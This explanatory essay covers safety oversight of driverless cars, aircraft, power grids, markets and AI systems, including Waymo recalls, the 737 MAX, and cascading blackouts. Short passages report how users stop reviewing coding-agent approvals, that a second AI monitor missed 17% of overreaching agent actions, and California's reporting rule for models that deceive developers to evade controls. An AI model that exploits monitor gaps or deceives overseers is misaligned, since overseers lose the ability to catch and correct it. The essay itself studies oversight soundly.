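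A company also needs enough people. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The number of people busy at any moment is, on average:

3,000 × 30 / 7,200 = 12.5

If the cars need help ten times as often, they will keep 125 people busy at all times. Real cars may need more help than those in the first case. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, which would keep 60 to 120 people busy for a fleet of 3,000.

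Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds. The assistants would be idle most of the time. If each car instead asked after every 12 minutes of driving, the assistants could not keep up. They could answer only 140 requests a minute, which is as many as 1,680 moving cars would make. The fleet would settle at about 1,680 cars moving, 70 getting help, and 1,250 stopped in a queue for about nine minutes each.

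### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo had introduced these confirmations when its fleet was smaller, and said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

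The explanation is plausible, since a sudden rise in requests would produce this kind of queue. Residents' videos show cars standing still at dark junctions but don't show why they stopped, and a lost phone connection could have looked the same from the pavement. The request logs and waiting times would show whether the queue was the cause. The figure of 7,000 crossings is also incomplete without the number of cars that got stuck and how long they were stuck, which Waymo's explanation didn't give.

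A staffing plan based on an ordinary day assumes that cars mostly need help at different times. The power cut caused many of them to request help at once. Stopping is normally the cautious choice, but it became a hazard when many cars stopped in the middle of a city with no working traffic lights.

### Approving what AI agents do

People who use AI agents to write software have a similar job, because an agent can ask them for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company worried that people who approve so often stop reading what they approve.

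A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user refuses all ten, plus 60 harmless ones that aren't what they wanted. A careless user refuses 70 at random and catches an average of 0.7 dangerous requests. Both users approve 93% of the requests. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to plant dangerous requests and count how many each user refused.

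In an Anthropic study published in February 2026, new users let an AI agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That can be a sensible use of attention, but it gives them the same task as the operator in Tempe, and some of an agent's actions, such as deleting files, take less than a second.

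Anthropic has since offered a mode in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the company's tests, this second model missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Its reviews should stay equally thorough over time because it doesn't get tired, but a user who relies on it will have even less reason to check the agent's actions.

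## Certification, recalls and learning from accidents

A regulator may still catch a danger that designers, testers and supervisors have all missed. American regulators check airliners before they carry passengers, but investigate cars mostly after something has gone wrong. In both cases, regulators get much of their information about a system from the company that makes it.

### How a regulator comes to know a system

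An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The maker proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule, then carries out the analyses and tests. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check all this work, so it authorises some of the maker's employees to approve parts of it on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an outside official could, but the company pays them.

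Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can sell them without waiting for NHTSA's approval. The standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, among other things, but include no test of whether software can drive. If complaints, crash reports or news stories suggest a defect, NHTSA can investigate and, if necessary, order a recall. A company that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days.

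States can add their own checks. California's DMV issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict or withdraw those permits. Cruise, for example, is no longer allowed to run a driverless service in the state or test its cars there without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

Approval before use can stop a danger before it hurts anyone, but officials have to rely on predictions. Defect investigators can use evidence from real roads, which exists only because people have already faced the danger.

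### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like the earlier models. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

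Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, according to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives. The first version worked only at high speed. It needed both a steep angle and a high g-force to activate, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where g-forces are smaller. It dropped the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

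Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that allows roughly one failure in 100,000 flight hours and requires less analysis than the more serious ones. That rating depended on pilots reacting correctly within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered MCAS without the false speed and stall warnings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off. Pilots would have to find the right response amid all these alarms, without having learned from their manuals that MCAS existed.

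The FAA was poorly placed to question the rating. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

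On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the tail motor, and they landed safely. The crew's written report did not mention cutting the power, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. The next morning, another crew counteracted MCAS more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

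The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 7 November it ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for cutting the power, and Boeing began to change the software. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency considered the risk acceptable for the months the fix would take.

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was hard to reconcile with the crash that had just happened. It assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, so if each flew for 30 years, there would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 246 MAXs were flying in November 2018, and the type had been in service for 17 months, so the fleet had accumulated at most about 350 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash by then was less than 4%. The FAA therefore had good reason to suspect that the danger was greater than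 it had estimated.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had cut electric power to the tail's stabilizer, as the FAA's order described, but at that speed they could not move it by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other countries. The MAX returned to service after 20 months with software that compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull.

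The FAA already had rules for dangerous single failures, but they did not protect passengers from MCAS because its severity rating was wrong. That rating was based on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

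NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, describes how a software update led cars that were waiting for a school bus to sometimes drive on. The cars already had instructions not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car moved on. The instruction and the better predictions were each reasonable, but the combination was dangerous.

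1. In mid-September 2025, Waymo deployed the release widely. The first known violation occurred on 22 September.
2. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason.
3. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction on every affected car.
4. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving at school times, as the Austin school district had requested. The email, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), refers to 19 violations that the district had documented.
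5. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

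On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based partly on the agency's filing.

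The repair may have partly worked even if most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair. If violations continued for another four months, until March, most would have come after the repair even if the monthly number had fallen by almost half. A growing fleet would also add violations. But the repair clearly didn't stop them, and outsiders can't calculate the rate because the total in NHTSA's filing is confidential.

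Much of the evidence came from outside both Waymo and the regulator. The bus in January had cameras on its stop arms, and the school district kept its own records. Few other victims or bystanders have a camera that records what happened.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with freeway construction. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

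Waymo restricted freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

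California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo cars had repeatedly entered construction zones and one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) says three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 on 5 November, so this was probably one of the eight earlier incidents, unless one of the dates is wrong. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city.

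On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one recall, which concerned closed lanes, had no permanent repair yet, so the cars were staying off freeways. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

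| Recall filed | Fault | Cars | Repair | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software | No collisions |
| May 2026 | Not stopping for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on where and when cars drive | One empty car entered a flooded road |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software and changes to operations | No collisions listed |
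| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet; cars stay off freeways | No collisions or injuries |
| November 2026 | Misjudging manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software | One collision |

Adding up the recall totals overstates the number of defective cars, because most cars appear in several recalls. Waymo calls recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and its injury rate on city streets supports its claim to be safer there than human drivers. But an average over all driving is a poor measure of the danger to a particular group, such as people repairing a freeway at night.

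The 13 entries from April and May fall on only three dates. Cars that run the same software can all misread the same closure, whereas a human driver makes that mistake alone. The number of entries therefore overstates how many different situations the software mishandled. The clustering also shows how quickly one fault can put many cars among workers.

### Why a repair can miss the problem

Engineers usually repair the cause they have found, but the same hazard can have other causes. Waymo corrected software that moved the car out of a bus's way. In January, however, the car had stopped and requested help, and the remote worker's wrong answer led to the same violation. A broader repair would keep the car still whenever it detects an extended stop arm, even if a remote worker tells it to go. But a bus with a broken stop arm could then hold the car there indefinitely.

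Many repairs also change the priority of competing goals. The June update made Waymo's cars prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards. But a car that reacts too readily to a stray cone might slow down in fast traffic and cause a crash behind it. Engineers can test for this, but they first have to think of the situations in which the old priority was right.

Avoiding a past accident when it is replayed in simulation is weak evidence that a repair works, because engineers designed the repair for that accident. They also need to test it in new encounters. To show with 95% confidence that repaired cars wrongly pass fewer than one in every 1,000 stopped school buses, the fleet would have to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation.

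Restricting where a system operates is often the safest immediate repair. After the empty car entered a flooded road in April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from similar roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing its final repair when it filed the recall. These restrictions don't require the software to handle the hazard, but Waymo must know where the hazard might appear.

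Software updates have an advantage over traditional recalls because owners don't have to bring their cars in, which many never do. Waymo, which owns its fleet, installed the school-bus correction on every car in less than two weeks. But that speed also let the faulty release reach the fleet before anyone had seen its effects on a school run.

### What made flying safer

Aviation shows that learning from accidents can produce enormous improvements. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death per boarding on the world's passenger airlines in a 2024 study:

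| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer by this measure, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. The following year was worse, with an Air India crash that killed 260 people, including some on the ground, and a collision between a passenger jet and an army helicopter over Washington that killed 67. Yearly death totals vary widely because one airliner can carry hundreds of people.

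Better engines, radar and navigation account for part of the improvement, and their effect is hard to separate from that of oversight. But several practices turned accidents into changes across the industry.

**Independent investigation.** The NTSB neither certifies aircraft nor runs airlines, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because they have the technical knowledge, but the board writes the conclusions. It can only recommend changes, which the FAA sometimes refuses to make.

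**Shared data.** In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for near misses, and the FAA agreed to limit penalties for people who reported unintentional mistakes. The reports went to NASA because it had no power to punish pilots.

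Regulators can still fail to act on data they have. After the 2025 collision over Washington, the NTSB found records of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had this information before the crash but had not closed the helicopter route.

Airliner designs change slowly. A design can stay in service for decades, and its maker needs approval for significant changes, so lessons from one flight apply to thousands of later ones. Slow change also delays improvements, and it doesn't help if a maker presents a large change as a small one, as Boeing did with MCAS.

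When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and airlines can't legally fly the affected aircraft unless they comply. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Crashes into the ground became much rarer, particularly after later versions of the equipment added terrain maps.

### Which of these exist for AI

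Driverless cars have parts of this system. The NTSB investigates selected cases, including the one involving Austin school buses. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA can order recalls. But no law requires makers to share near misses with their competitors, and driving software changes far faster than an aircraft does.

General AI systems have much less. No public body routinely investigates their failures in the way the NTSB investigates air crashes, and companies replace models too quickly for years of experience with one version to accumulate. Lawmakers have started with duties to report serious incidents, which differ in what they cover:

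| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | Not yet effective in practice |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | In force |
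| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the rules for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

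Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident does not include near misses. If a similar rule applied to driverless cars, Waymo would not have had to report any of the times its cars entered closed lanes in October and November, because nobody was hurt. California's regulator acted on those cases before any car hit a worker.

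California's AI law requires companies to report one kind of incident even if no one is hurt. This is when a model deceives the company in order to evade its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law's other categories are narrow, and include a loss of control or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or death. An AI agent that deleted a hospital's records without injuring anyone would probably fall outside these categories, though the hospital and other users would have much to learn from the case.

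Sharing is limited too. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, which are exempt from public disclosure, and will publish its first anonymised annual summary in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it did for pilots, but NASA also warns other crews about specific hazards. An annual summary without names or technical details would be much less useful to an engineer.

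Regulators also differ in their power to require repairs. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of its reporting rules, but the law doesn't let its Office of Emergency Services order a company to fix or withdraw a model.

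## How faults spread through power grids, aviation and markets

Recalls and investigations take weeks or months. In a power grid, an air traffic network or a stock market, a small fault can affect millions of people before anyone has worked out what it is. Such events often follow the same course:

1. Something small fails, such as a power line or a router.
2. The people in charge lose sight of the system, or can't control it.
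3. Automatic equipment elsewhere reacts, often just as its designers intended, and adds to the problem.
4. Each reaction sets off others, faster than people can respond.

The last two steps are a cascade, in which each failure causes further failures. Perrow expected failures to spread this quickly wherever tight coupling leaves people no time to intervene.

| Event | Trigger | Time to spread | Time to recover |
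|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Power lines touching trees | An hour in Ohio, then six minutes | Up to four days in parts of the United States |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | A large automated sale (disputed) | About 13 minutes | About 15 minutes for most prices |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | 45 minutes | The firm needed a rescue within days |
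| UK flight planning, August 2023 | One flight plan | Less than 20 seconds | About six hours for the system, days for passengers |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Rising voltage | About 90 seconds | About 16 hours |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | A flood of data from a router | Not published | Almost five hours |

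Nobody has shown that AI caused any of these events. The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed rules people had written, as far as the published accounts show. CrowdStrike's security software uses AI, but an ordinary programming error made it crash.

### A simple model of a cascade

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. Each of the R failures in the first round starts its own chain, which is on average as large as the whole. If the expected total is T, then T = 1 + R × T, so

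T = 1/(1 − R)

This holds only when R is below 1. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for rare events) with mean R, the chance that the first failure causes no others is e^(−R).

| R | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

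R is the average number of further faults that each fault causes. An R of 0.9 is hard to tell from 0.99 day to day, because in both cases about four faults in ten cause no further faults, but the average cascade is ten times as large at 0.99. If R is above 1, the expected number of faults has no limit, and a cascade that gets going will probably continue until the system runs out of parts or something interrupts it.

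The model treats all failures as alike, whether they affect a single house or a hospital. It ignores repairs, the layout of the network and failures that share a cause. It also keeps R constant, although the surviving lines in a power grid have to carry the load of the failed ones, which makes them more likely to fail. Ian Dobson, an engineer at Iowa State University, found this pattern in records of American power lines, where later rounds of a cascade spread more readily than the first. The model also ignores how long each round takes, which matters because people can interrupt a cascade whose rounds take ten minutes each but not one whose rounds take a second.

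### The blackout of August 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 started slowly. At about 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), three high-voltage lines then touched overgrown trees and shut off, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, so none was overloaded, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

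A nuclear plant and a neighbouring company phoned FirstEnergy's operators about lines that seemed to have failed, but the operator who took one of the neighbour's calls dismissed it as wrong or irrelevant. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid, received data on the first failure but didn't discover the failure until that evening. Its screens showed that a circuit breaker had opened, but staff had to look up which line it belonged to.

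FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 but did not realise that the alarms were still not working until an operator told them at 15:42. A full restart would have fixed the alarms, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

General Electric, which made the software, later traced the alarm failure to a race condition, the kind of timing fault that had killed two patients in Tyler, Texas. The company told the journalist Kevin Poulsen that the software had run for more than three million hours in total without this fault appearing.

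At 16:05:57 another major line, by then overloaded, shut off. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit, responded to the heavy flows and low voltages as if they were short circuits and disconnected more lines. Generators shut themselves down to avoid damage. By 16:12, an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

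The blackout stopped spreading partly because the grid broke into pieces. Most of New England separated from the failing area and kept its power because it had roughly enough generation for its own needs. Quebec's grid was hardly affected because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current links, which don't transmit this kind of disturbance.

The model fits the last six minutes much better than the first hour. All three lines failed because trees had grown too tall beneath them, not because one line's failure overloaded the others, although the extra load may have made the later ones sag a little more. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the grid's standards body, argued that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose" and placed responsibility on the people and organisations in charge of clearing trees. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, as was normal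 in the industry, and no mandatory standard required more. The task force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules compulsory, with penalties, and Congress did so in 2005.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Earlier blackouts had involved low voltages and overloaded lines, but Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the voltage was too high.

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage. When a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further.

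ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a panel that the association of European grid operators set up, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of its findings, give this sequence:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.
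2. From 12:32:00, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less.
3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and 355 megawatts of generation went with it.
4. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected. Another 928 megawatts in several provinces followed within two seconds.
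5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

More than 50 million people lost power. The disconnection from France kept the blackout from spreading to the rest of Europe, apart from a small area near the Spanish border. In Spain and Portugal, some attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's grid was back by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00.

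Several defences against high voltage were weak at once. Some conventional power stations meant to help control the voltage reached the required level less than 75% of the time. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. Spain also let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in the rest of Europe, while generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected before the rules allowed.

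The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to sudden change that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with Europe's. This undermines a popular explanation, which blamed the cascade on a lack of spinning generators in a grid with so much solar power.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout in Spain and Portugal as the first on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose. Emergency plans in both countries were designed for a shortage of power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its defences had worked as planned but could not isolate this type of incident.

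The speed of the cascade was new, but experts already knew about much of what made it possible. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an article from the UK Energy Research Centre, argues that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". High voltage is common on a sunny day when local solar power leaves the main grid lightly loaded. An incident in south-eastern Europe in 2024 had similar root causes. Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve a new rule. A hazard analysis could have started from that gap in the rules and examined what would happen if the voltage rose quickly.

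### One flight plan and one router

Britain's air traffic control provider, NATS, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into a form that its controllers can use. On the morning of 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points with the code DVL, one at Deauville in France and one at Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles apart.

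The software looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace and picked the wrong DVL waypoint. The exit therefore appeared to come before the entry, and the software shut itself down to avoid giving controllers incorrect data. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down. As with the two identical units on Ariane 5, the backup offered no protection against an input that the main system could not handle. The software had previously processed more than 15 million flight plans.

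Planes in the air were in no immediate danger because controllers had about four hours of stored data. But the engineers didn't fix the fault in that time. The on-call engineer who could carry out a full restart had to travel from home to the site, and NATS waited more than four hours to ask the software's maker for help. Staff entered flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of up to 400, and NATS limited the number of flights for safety. An independent review for the UK's aviation regulator found that more than 700,000 passengers suffered cancellations or delays. NATS has since changed the software. More generally, a system should set aside a plan it can't interpret and continue processing the rest.

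In the United States, a network fault caused a similar problem on 13 November 2026. According to the FAA's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the agency's telecommunications network, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m.

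Engineers traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. When L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilized. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers involved and on about 60 similar ones. About 3,500 planes were in the air when the ground stop began, and all of them landed safely because some radios and radars kept working. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reported more than 10,000 delayed flights. Operators also cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the fault.

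The explanations of the cause don't quite match:

- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a switch from copper to fibre made worse, as Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports. It has asked the router's maker for a software change.
- The head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).
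- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a configuration error and inadequate monitoring had contributed, as Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports. Duffy said L3Harris had not watched the network closely enough during the upgrade and that the FAA also needed to improve its monitoring.

All three accounts could be partly right, since a wrong setting can make two routers incompatible. But each implies a different repair, and all three speakers have an interest in who is blamed. The FAA attributes the instability to its old network rather than its modernisation programme. The contractor says the trouble arose where new equipment connected to old, which is a risk in any gradual upgrade.

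### The flash crash and Knight Capital

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the manager used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

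High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the seller's program sell faster. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 18,000, even though nobody new wants to buy.

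Meanwhile, the fall spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that automatically paused trading when prices moved too sharply, so that people could check the data. This was prudent for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a penny. At one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. The price soon began to recover, and most shares had recovered by 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

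The CME disputed that the large sale caused the crash. It said the sale made up less than 9% of the volume while it was under way, and that the manager had sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising again. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel in order to push prices down. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, and to wire fraud. The CFTC said his orders had contributed to the crash.

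Sarao probably wasn't the main cause. He switched off his program about five minutes before the lowest point, and he had used similar methods on other days without a crash. The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. Another group, led by Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The large sale is the most likely trigger, although the market might have absorbed it on a calmer day. Whatever the trigger was, the automatic reactions spread the fall.

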